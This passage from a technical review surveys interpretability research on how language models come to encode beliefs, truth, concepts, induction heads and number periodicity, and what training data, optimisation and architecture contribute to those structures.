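The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the model could update one without changing the others. Within each subspace, sequences with similar predictions were close together.

Keeping a separate belief about each variable loses no accuracy if the variables stay independent once the reader has seen the tokens. The researchers broke this independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. A reader who can't tell which tokens are genuine should trust or distrust all five parts of a token together, which separate beliefs can't represent. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

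Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts. It could also arise because the model learns the strongest patterns first, as already seen in word vectors, if the separate beliefs account for most of the possible improvement. Recurrent networks partly showed a similar pattern, so any such preference isn't specific to transformers.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

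All these processes are artificial, and nobody can write down the latent variables of English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known latent variable to generated text. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B generate 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, arranged in a ring. At each token, the steering direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-weight transformer on the documents alone.

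Jerpelea knew exactly how the text was made, so he could compute what an ideal reader would believe about the current direction. Such a reader would identify the direction for 76% of tokens. A linear probe on the new model identified it for 58%, and the probe's outputs explained 49% of the variation in the ideal reader's beliefs.

A comparison model trained on text without steering did poorly. A second was trained on text in which the steering jumped to any of the other seven directions, and its probe still explained 41%. So the model trained on the ring had mostly learned to recognise each direction from its effect on the words. Knowledge of the ring added about eight percentage points, but that advantage disappeared before the first switch in each document, where the order of the ring doesn't help.

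Jerpelea also asked whether the eight directions lay on a ring inside the model, as months do. The averages for each direction initially appeared to form a ring in the two leading principal components, but they included tokens just after a switch, whose activations still contained traces of the neighbouring direction. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, that ring disappeared. A ring in the right order remained in another plane and explained 38% of the variation between the averages. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders, while in both comparison models it fitted no better than a typical one.

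This is direct evidence from retraining that changing how a latent variable moves also changes the geometry of its values. It doesn't show that belief updating causes the ring, because the co-occurrence theory would predict a ring too. Neighbouring directions influence adjacent stretches of text, so the words they make more likely co-occur more often.

Evidence from ordinary language models is much weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes, without knowing in advance what the corners might mean. For five of the 13 candidates, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson steered the model towards its corners. It seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Even for this candidate,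 position helped only near the corners, and not for the mixtures in between, which should represent uncertain beliefs.

### Why true and false statements separate

Researchers have repeatedly found that a plane in a language model's activation space separates true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome". The training objective doesn't measure whether a statement is true, and a model has to predict false text as well as true text.

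*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tracking truth helps a model predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. The paper calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a text says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model should raise the probability that it will also say the Earth is flat. The unstated property could also be broader than truth, such as what kind of person is writing.

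To check the hypothesis, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This is only indirect support, because the labels describe events. An article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign contains an event labeled false but no false statement. The clustering could therefore come from articles that deny several things rather than from unreliable articles.

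### What a model gains from tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a small artificial dataset in which truth was the only useful clue. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

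Suppose there are |A| possible attributes, where |A| is large, and the model has memorised all the correct ones. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction for the last token gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly. If it uses the first pair to work out whether the example is true, it can be certain in one case and spread its prediction evenly in the other. The average losses are

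$$L_{\text{ignoring}} \approx H_2(\rho) + (1-\rho)\log|A|, \qquad L_{\text{using}} = (1-\rho)\log|A|$$

and the saving is the difference,

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 0.69. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.056.

Even that small benefit was enough for the model to learn to track truth. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but it still gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first pair. After around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false examples, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a false pair. This order makes sense because a model can't detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has learned that the answer is "Paris".

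### Why layer normalisation matters

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step inside transformers, turned out to be essential in this small model. A simplified example shows why. Let an activation have three coordinates, of which the first is always 1, the second stands for "Paris" and the third for "Rome". The subject "capital of France" adds 1 to the "Paris" coordinate, because the model has memorised the answer. The token "Paris" subtracts 1 from the same coordinate. "Rome" works the same way with "capital of Italy". The four combinations are

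- France, Paris: (1, 0, 0)
- Italy, Rome: (1, 0, 0)
- France, Rome: (1, 1, −1)
- Italy, Paris: (1, −1, 1)

No plane can separate the true pairs from the false ones, because the average of the two false vectors is the true vector. But the true vectors have length 1 and the false ones have length 1.73. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the first coordinate at 1 for true pairs and reduces it to 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.8 on that coordinate separates them.

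The same rescaling also affects the next prediction. After a true pair, it makes the memorised answer to the second question larger relative to everything else, so the model is more confident. After a false pair, that answer is smaller and competes with the leftover answer to the first question.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a plane separates the classes in their simplest model when it includes normalisation, but not when it doesn't. In a version where they trained all the weights, a probe applied before the normalisation step did no better than always guessing the more common class, but a probe applied after that step worked.

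### Truth without any false statements

In the simplest model, the same structure appeared even when every training example was true. Truth never varies in such data, so tracking it does not reduce the loss ($H_2(1) = 0$).

The structure arises here as a side effect of memorising facts. After "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality", the activation contains the memorised "Paris" as well as "British". Normalisation fixes the activation's total length, so the memorised "Paris" reduces the share available for "British". Training therefore makes the token "Paris" cancel the memorised "Paris". When the model sees "Rome" after "capital of France", the memorised "Paris" is not cancelled, so the activation differs from that of a true statement, even though the model has never seen a false one before.

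The co-occurrence of true statements can therefore produce a truth direction, but it isn't required. However, the simplest model has fixed attention, which gives equal weight to all the tokens so far. When the researchers also trained the attention, using only true examples, the model learned to ignore the first pair and no truth direction formed. With ρ = 0.999, one eventually formed, though later than with more false examples.

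### Truth in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also saw the two phases when they trained small standard transformers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. The sentences came from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts and false alternatives.

They then tested Llama-3-8B, which had learned from ordinary text. The probability of correctly answering a question about what language someone speaks was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the average difference between layer 11 activations for true and false sentences raised that probability, even after false sentences. This difference therefore affects the model's answers, and the model uses earlier falsehoods as evidence about later statements, as the hypothesis predicts.

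Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published snapshots from its training, only partly matched the theory. At step 1,000 it completed 0.6% of the facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.47, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end of training, these had risen to 87.5% and 0.83. But the probe improved gradually while the model was still memorising, with no sudden second phase. The researchers also found no sign that normalisation created the separation.

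Large models may therefore use a different mechanism from the small model. Researchers would also need to retrain models to show whether the clustering of true and false statements in real text causes the direction in large models.

"Truth" in these experiments also means only agreement with the most common claims about a subject in the training data. If most of the text repeated the same mistake, the mechanism would group that mistake with true statements.

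### Why are these variables encoded linearly?

Bayes' rule doesn't require a model to encode beliefs along straight directions. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without a linear encoding of the belief. Linearity must therefore come from somewhere else, and the output layer is an obvious candidate. From the softmax formula, the log-odds of any two tokens a and b are

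$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h_L$$

so the final activation always encodes these log-odds linearly. In the two-state example, the log-odds of A are $\log\frac{0.2+0.6q}{0.8-0.6q}$, where q is the probability of state 1. This is not a straight line, but it is close to one for most values of q. A linear probe could therefore read the belief fairly well even if the model encoded only the log-odds. That can't explain the two-bit task, where different beliefs give the same next-token prediction.

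*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a theory of concepts. In its model, every token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no latent variables, such as royal and male. A context determines some of these variables and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

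Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then for every such context vector h,

$$(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}})\cdot h = (u_{\text{man}} - u_{\text{woman}})\cdot h = \log\frac{p(\text{male})}{p(\text{female})}$$

The two difference vectors have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they must be identical within the space those vectors span. This condition resembles the one for analogies in word vectors and is just as strict. It fails in real text whenever the odds depend on the context, such as the occupation under discussion.

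### A second route through gradient descent

In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, linear directions appeared even when the latent variables depended on one another and the odds changed with the context. They attribute this to how gradient descent handles impossible tokens. After "She became the", the probability of "king" should be almost zero. Softmax can never produce exactly zero, so training keeps pushing "king" and "queen" apart in a direction determined by the contexts.

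Suppose the contexts are fixed and the difference vector v for a pair of words has the loss $e^{-v_1} + e^{-v_2}$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$v_i(t) = \log\left(t + e^{v_i(0)}\right)$$

Suppose king − queen starts at (0.3, −0.2) and man − woman starts at (−0.1, 0.4). These vectors point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.74. By t = 1,000, both are about (6.91, 6.91). The starting values now have little effect, so the two vectors are almost perfectly parallel.

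*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves a more general result for fixed context vectors that includes both routes. In one subspace, the weights converge to values that match the log-odds of the tokens that follow each context. In the perpendicular subspace, they grow without limit in the direction that best separates the tokens that follow a context from those that never do. A small penalty on the weights stops this growth but barely changes the direction.

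The theorems depend on strong assumptions:

- Jiang and colleagues assume that every combination of concepts has its own token, so that two tokens can differ in exactly one concept. Most of their results also assume that all combinations and contexts occur in training.
- Their gradient-descent theorems cover only the part of the task that involves a single concept. They require either fixed context vectors or starting vectors that are perpendicular and equally long.
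- Thrampoulidis assumes fixed context vectors with enough dimensions to match all the log-odds and separate the impossible tokens. In a real transformer, the context vectors change throughout training.

Some of these assumptions seem stronger than necessary. In simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. They stayed largely parallel when the researchers left out some contexts or reduced the number of dimensions. In Llama-2, the difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned more closely with the difference between French and Spanish words than with differences for unrelated concepts, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

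The theorems are also about the last activation and the output vectors, so they don't explain why the middle layers of Llama-3 represent truth linearly, or why a model should represent a fractal of beliefs linearly. They don't cover how often a fact must appear in training before the model represents its relation linearly.

Models can represent quantities with many possible values differently from yes-or-no concepts. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve's average and spread. As the researchers changed the average from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a curved path. Steering the activations in a straight line from one end of this path towards the other moved the predicted average but also made the predictions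 much too spread out. Steering along the path largely avoided this.

Linear probes could still tell the averages apart with up to 99% accuracy. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the path.

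## Which training texts produce a structure, and when does it appear?

Researchers can learn which texts produce a structure by retraining a model on altered text. They study when the structure forms by comparing snapshots of a model saved during training. Much of this work uses the Pythia models, which have 154 published snapshots each and were trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens.

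### Attention before it depends on context

For about the first hundred training steps, replacing the output of a model's attention heads with an average over the whole corpus makes its predictions only slightly worse. Micah Adler, John Byers and Mark Crovella, who call this average a mean field, showed this in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

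To compute the average, they ran the model over about 2 million tokens. For each head, they recorded how much attention a token s, such as "January", pays to another token t, such as "cold", when both are present. Let $W_{st}$ be the average of these amounts. In a new text, they replaced the head's actual attention weights with these averages, rescaled to add up to one. If no token appears twice, this gives

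$$\hat a_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z_s = \sum_t \hat a_{st}\,\mu_t$$

where the sums run over the tokens in the text so far, $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head reads from token t, and $\hat z_s$ is the new output. Suppose "January" pays an average attention of 0.3 to "cold", 0.1 to "a" and 0.1 to itself. In the text "a cold January", the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They would be the same for "cold a January", because the average ignores word order.

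Adler and colleagues made this replacement for the 1,000 most common tokens, which account for 65% of the text, in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights. Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths, although the loss had already fallen by more than 3. The effect became noticeable at around step 128 and grew quickly through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when the models learn to copy from earlier text.

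The replacement works early on because attention has hardly changed since the start of training. A head's attention varies from one token to another by a factor of only about 1.5 with random starting weights, compared with over 20 by the end of training. The early fall in the loss must therefore come mostly from changes to the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the vectors that attention moves.

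The same numbers explain how average attention is related to co-occurrence. Averaged over all texts that contain s, including those without t, the attention from s to t is

$$P_{st} = W_{st} \times \Pr(t \text{ is in the text before } s)$$

The second factor measures co-occurrence. As long as W is nearly the same for every t, P is nearly proportional to this factor, so each head adds a blend of the words that usually accompany s. As W begins to differ between tokens, average attention matches co-occurrence less closely.

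In finished models, co-occurrence is a rougher guide. Adler and colleagues tried to predict each token's average activation from layer to layer. Passing each token through the network on its own gave predictions with a mean cosine similarity to the true averages of 0.80 in GPT-2 and 0.69 in Gemma-2 2B. With a table of co-occurrences within five words, the similarities rose to 0.83 and 0.72, and with the measured average attention they rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Co-occurrence therefore supplied only about a third of the improvement from measured attention in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma. This suggests that attention in a finished model carries pairwise counts into the activations only loosely, though other parts of the network may still do so.

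Most of the advantage of larger models also comes from context. At the end of training, the three Pythia models had similar losses when the averages replaced their attention, but the larger ones had clearly lower losses with their own attention.

### Following features from one snapshot to the next

Researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each snapshot, but they would then have to work out which features in one dictionary correspond to which in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list of features for several snapshots at once. If $x_c$ is the activation for the same token at snapshot c, the crosscoder computes

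$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = D_c f + b_c$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat x_c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_{c,i}\rVert$$

Each snapshot c has its own matrices $E_c$ and $D_c$, but all the snapshots share the feature strengths f. The vector $d_{c,i}$ is the column of $D_c$ that gives feature i's direction at snapshot c. If the model has no feature for plural nouns at some snapshot, a long vector there would add errors and increase the penalty, so training shrinks the vector almost to zero. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each snapshot, and the angle between its vectors at two snapshots shows how far the feature's direction has turned.

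*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 snapshots. Some features already existed in the random starting network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, when attention starts to change, then recovered and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features also changed direction then, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. There are no published snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000, so the turning point can't be dated more precisely.

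After forming, most features lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak (0.31 across 100 features).

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features matter for choosing the correct singular or plural verb. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set a feature to zero. A feature's share at a snapshot is its effect at that snapshot divided by the sum of its effects at all the snapshots. The table shows the shares for some features of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

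| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model already chose the correct verb over 90% of the time after 4 billion training tokens. Its accuracy hardly changed after that, but the features behind this behaviour kept changing for a long time. The model relied more on features for particular tokens early on, and more on features for grammatical classes later.

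BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, showed a similar shift. Several of its early features worked in only one language, such as one for the English word "that". Later features included one for relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. By the end of training, the European languages shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation.

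The shares have limits as evidence. They compare a feature only with itself at other points in training, so a share of 0.99 doesn't mean the feature has a large effect. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, and named the features by reading the passages that activated them most.

The order in which features appear seems to conflict with the theory of word vectors, in which broad categories separate before narrow ones. This may be because even a random network gives every token its own embedding, so features for single tokens can exist before the model has learned anything. The model then has to learn which tokens belong together, and it could learn broad groups before narrow ones. Neither crosscoder study tested this explanation.

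### How often does a fact have to appear?

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how the linear representation of a relation depends on how often its facts appear in the training data. The researchers started with 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays, but left one out because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica".

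Each fact has a subject, such as Miles Davis, and an object, such as the trumpet. Let s be the activation for the subject in a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear steps lie between them, but for some relations a single linear formula comes close:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

To find W, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each coordinate of s would change each coordinate of o. They averaged these rates over eight examples, then multiplied the result by a constant chosen for each relation. The vector b is the average of what remains.

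A good linear formula should also work in reverse. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", researchers can use W to calculate the required change in s. The causality score is the proportion of such edits that produce the intended answer. Merullo and colleagues preferred it to checking whether the formula gives the same answers as the model, because a poorly trained model may give nearly the same answer every time, which a formula can easily match.

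They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in a training sequence. For the two OLMo models, whose training data are public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and did this for eight snapshots. The causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation. Its correlations with how often the subjects and objects appeared separately were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59.

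The average causality score was over 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (which has 6 billion weights), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations with enough co-occurrences already had high scores at the earliest snapshot, after 41 billion tokens, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the stage of training. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell, especially since GPT-J was also trained on different data.

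Some knowledge doesn't fit this pattern. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 0.44. Each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average in the training data. So a model can answer questions about a relation well even when no single linear formula covers it.

The relationship is strong enough to give rough estimates of how often objects appear in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a model to the linearity measures from OLMo and used it to predict these counts for GPT-J. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. But some predictions were far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the prediction was 5,826 when the question was about Prince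 William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

All of this evidence is correlational, and relations that appear often also differ in other ways. For example, countries and capitals appear in many kinds of text, while stars and constellations appear mostly in texts about astronomy. Pair counts could partly reflect this wider range of text, which was enough for word2vec to complete many analogies about capitals in Chiang and colleagues' deletion experiment. To test whether there is a true threshold, researchers could add sentences that mention stars with their constellations until each pair appears 2,000 times, then retrain the model and measure the causality score.

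### Heads that copy from earlier text

Researchers have done this kind of retraining for induction heads, attention heads that copy from earlier in a text. If "Ms Vance" appears in an article and the word "Ms" appears again, an induction head makes "Vance" more likely to come next.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. At the first "Vance", a previous-token head adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", the induction head attends to the position with that information, which is "Vance", and raises the probability that "Vance" comes next. This works for names the model has never seen, and even for random tokens.

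Researchers therefore measure induction heads on a sequence of s random tokens repeated twice. Position s + i contains the same token as position i, so the head should attend to position i + 1. Its prefix-matching score is the average attention it pays to the correct position:

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

In Pythia, these heads form between about steps 1,000 and 2,000. In Ge and colleagues' study of Pythia-6.9B, features that recorded the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that helped to continue a repeated pattern appeared much later than the heads, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Researchers may therefore date a mechanism differently depending on whether they look at attention or at features in a middle layer.

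In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its input to make better predictions, without any change in its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, measures it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which is negative when the additional context helps. This measure improved suddenly during training, at the same time as induction heads appeared, and Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads cause much of in-context learning.

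Adler and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines when models start to use context, because all three Pythia models started to do so after the same number of tokens. But these models also process the same number of tokens per step, so they had received the same number of weight updates, which could be the cause instead. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) supports this second explanation. It found that the start of reliable copying didn't depend on the number of tokens, and it proposes that the start depends on the number of updates and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

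### Which texts speed up induction heads?

The idea that particular properties of data encourage in-context learning goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), by Stephanie Chan and colleagues. They found that two properties, burstiness and a long tail of rare items, affect whether a model learns from context or stores information in its weights. Data are bursty when an item appears many times in one place and hardly at all elsewhere, as a surname might in a news article, and long-tailed when they contain many rare items. A model has little chance to memorise anything about a rare surname, but it can learn to look back at how the article used it.

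Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to individual samples of training text. They used an influence function, which estimates how a result would change if one sample had slightly more weight in training. Let $\mathcal{L}(z)$ be the loss on sample z, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. If z gets a small extra weight ε, the best setting of the model's weights θ moves by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$. The effect on any quantity g, per unit of extra weight, is therefore

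$$I(z, g) = -\nabla g^\top H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and an average loss of $2(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at θ = 1 and has H = 4. If the slope at this point is −0.8 for the loss on z and 3 for g, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−0.8) = 0.6. Giving z an extra weight of 0.1 would therefore raise g by about 0.06.

For induction heads, g measures how much a head raises the score of the correct token to copy in a repeated random sequence. Calculating H for a whole language model would be impractical, so Chen and colleagues approximated it for only the weights of the head being studied. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but they applied it while the heads were still forming. The scores are therefore only estimates, and testing them requires retraining.

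Chen and colleagues tested how selected training samples affect the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. For the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the top 100,000. In one set of runs, they stopped the model from learning from the selected samples, which made up at most 10% of the total. In another, they repeated those samples. Excluding the selected samples slowed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Excluding random samples had almost no effect, and repeating the selected samples worked better than adding random ones. They found similar effects for previous-token heads.

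Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML (a format that labels pieces of data), LaTeX (a format for scientific documents), computer code, database rows and a nonsense string that repeated "Aczg". This makes sense because copying is an especially good way to predict such text.

Chen and colleagues compared the selected samples with others that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and were similar in subject and predictability. The selected samples still had the larger effect, so repeated phrases alone didn't explain it.

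The researchers also tested whether the samples' form, rather than their content, mattered. They had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the four models' induction scores at the end of the test period by 10–16%. In the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model worked better than patterns found with the largest.

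The influential samples were spread evenly through training, so their arrival can't explain why induction heads appear suddenly. Samples from steps 1,000–1,100 or 1,900–2,000 also worked when the researchers moved them to steps 1,400–1,500, so their exact position mattered little. Training order can still leave traces in a model's activations, however. Induction heads still developed when the model learned from only 5% of the samples during the critical period.

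The final scores were similar with and without the changes, so the selected samples affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. The truth direction in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model also appeared suddenly without a sudden change in the data.

These retraining experiments are much stronger evidence of causation than the correlation between fact frequency and linearity, but they cover only small models. Chen and colleagues identified influential samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain those models. They also tried the method on features from sparse autoencoders. Other researchers have used attribution to trace persona features to web documents.

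### Training without a reward for copying

Deleting 10% of the samples still leaves plenty of text in which copying helps prediction. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive to copy throughout training. They left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the text. In "Ms Vance called and Ms Vance left", the second "Vance" is left out because "Ms Vance" has appeared before, but the second "Ms" still counts. Every token remains in the model's input, but predicting the omitted ones correctly doesn't lower the loss.

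This rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. Copying helps predict so much of the text that other samples could make up for the ones Chen and colleagues deleted.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion weights each, one with the usual loss and one with this rule. They tested both on repeated random tokens and on 34 tasks that require producing a new answer from five examples. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". In some of these tasks, the correct answer can appear in one of the examples by chance, so they ran a second version that prevented this.

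| | Usual loss | Repeated pairs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer never in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random hardly affected copying, which was 93.5% accurate at step 5,000. The effect therefore came from which tokens were left out, not from the smaller amount of training. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

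So changing the training data can determine the outcome as well as the pace, if the change is large enough and lasts throughout training. Şahin and colleagues also describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who found that giving tokens different weights in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters.

On the 34 tasks, the altered model learned to produce new answers from examples at about the same time as the ordinary one, without a sudden rise in induction heads. This bears on Olsson and colleagues' proposal, and it seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that speeding up induction heads improved in-context learning and slowing them down made it worse.

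However, the two studies measured different abilities. Chen and colleagues compared the loss late in a text with the loss near the beginning, much as Olsson and colleagues had. Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they calculated it only for tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and the two models had similar scores. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that repetitive text could improve in-context learning through something other than induction heads.

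Other attention heads may matter more for producing new answers. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning rather than token by token. These heads work alongside ordinary induction heads and help models translate words. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Heads that copy by meaning still formed in Şahin and colleagues' altered model.

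The evidence from the 34 tasks has some weaknesses. Accuracy was low overall, and on translation it was about 4% for the ordinary model and 6% for the altered one. On three tasks about whole sentences, the altered model scored 9% when answers could appear in the examples, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. The main comparison used one training run each for the ordinary and altered models, though two further pairs of runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

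The altered model's remaining induction-like attention may come partly from its random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took a partly trained model with an early layer that recorded previous tokens, and inserted that layer's output into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most also had some of the highest scores in the fully trained ordinary model, which had started from the same random weights.

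## How much depends on architecture, optimizer, tokenizer and training order?

Besides the text and the loss, developers choose the network's design, the tokenizer, the order of the text and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how such choices affect the way language models represent whole numbers. They trained networks with different designs and optimizers on the same text, then altered the text and the tokenizer.

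### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each number n has one embedding, $x_n$. Fu and colleagues used a Fourier transform to look for patterns that repeat as n increases:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}$$

N is 1,000, and ν is a frequency with period 1/ν. The squared length of $F_\nu$, called the power, measures how strongly the embeddings vary at that period. For example, if even numbers have systematically different embeddings from odd ones, the power has a spike at period 2. The same kind of wave places the months on a circle.

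Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that was trained on natural text, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and older word vectors. The spikes appeared even when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a single value, its frequency in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than their neighbours, which is enough to produce a repeating pattern.

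A more demanding test is whether a linear probe can read n mod 10, the remainder after dividing by 10, which is simply the last digit. Fu and colleagues scored their probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing. With T equally common answers,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. They trained networks with roughly 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The transformer scored 85% on the last digit, which is an accuracy of 86.5%. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, stayed at chance, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

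### Why a spike is not enough

Sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder, such as even and odd for T = 2. The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far the classes' average embeddings are from the overall average. The within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far the embeddings are from the average of their own class. Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

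where $\Phi_T$ is the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T, and Tr adds up the scatter in all dimensions. The power therefore shows how far apart the class averages are, but not how much the classes overlap.

For example, in a small version of their construction, each number $n$ from 0 to 9 has a one-dimensional embedding, $x_n = (n \bmod 2) + B\lfloor n/2\rfloor$, where $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ is $n/2$ rounded down.

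| | Even numbers | Odd numbers | $S_B$ | $S_W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
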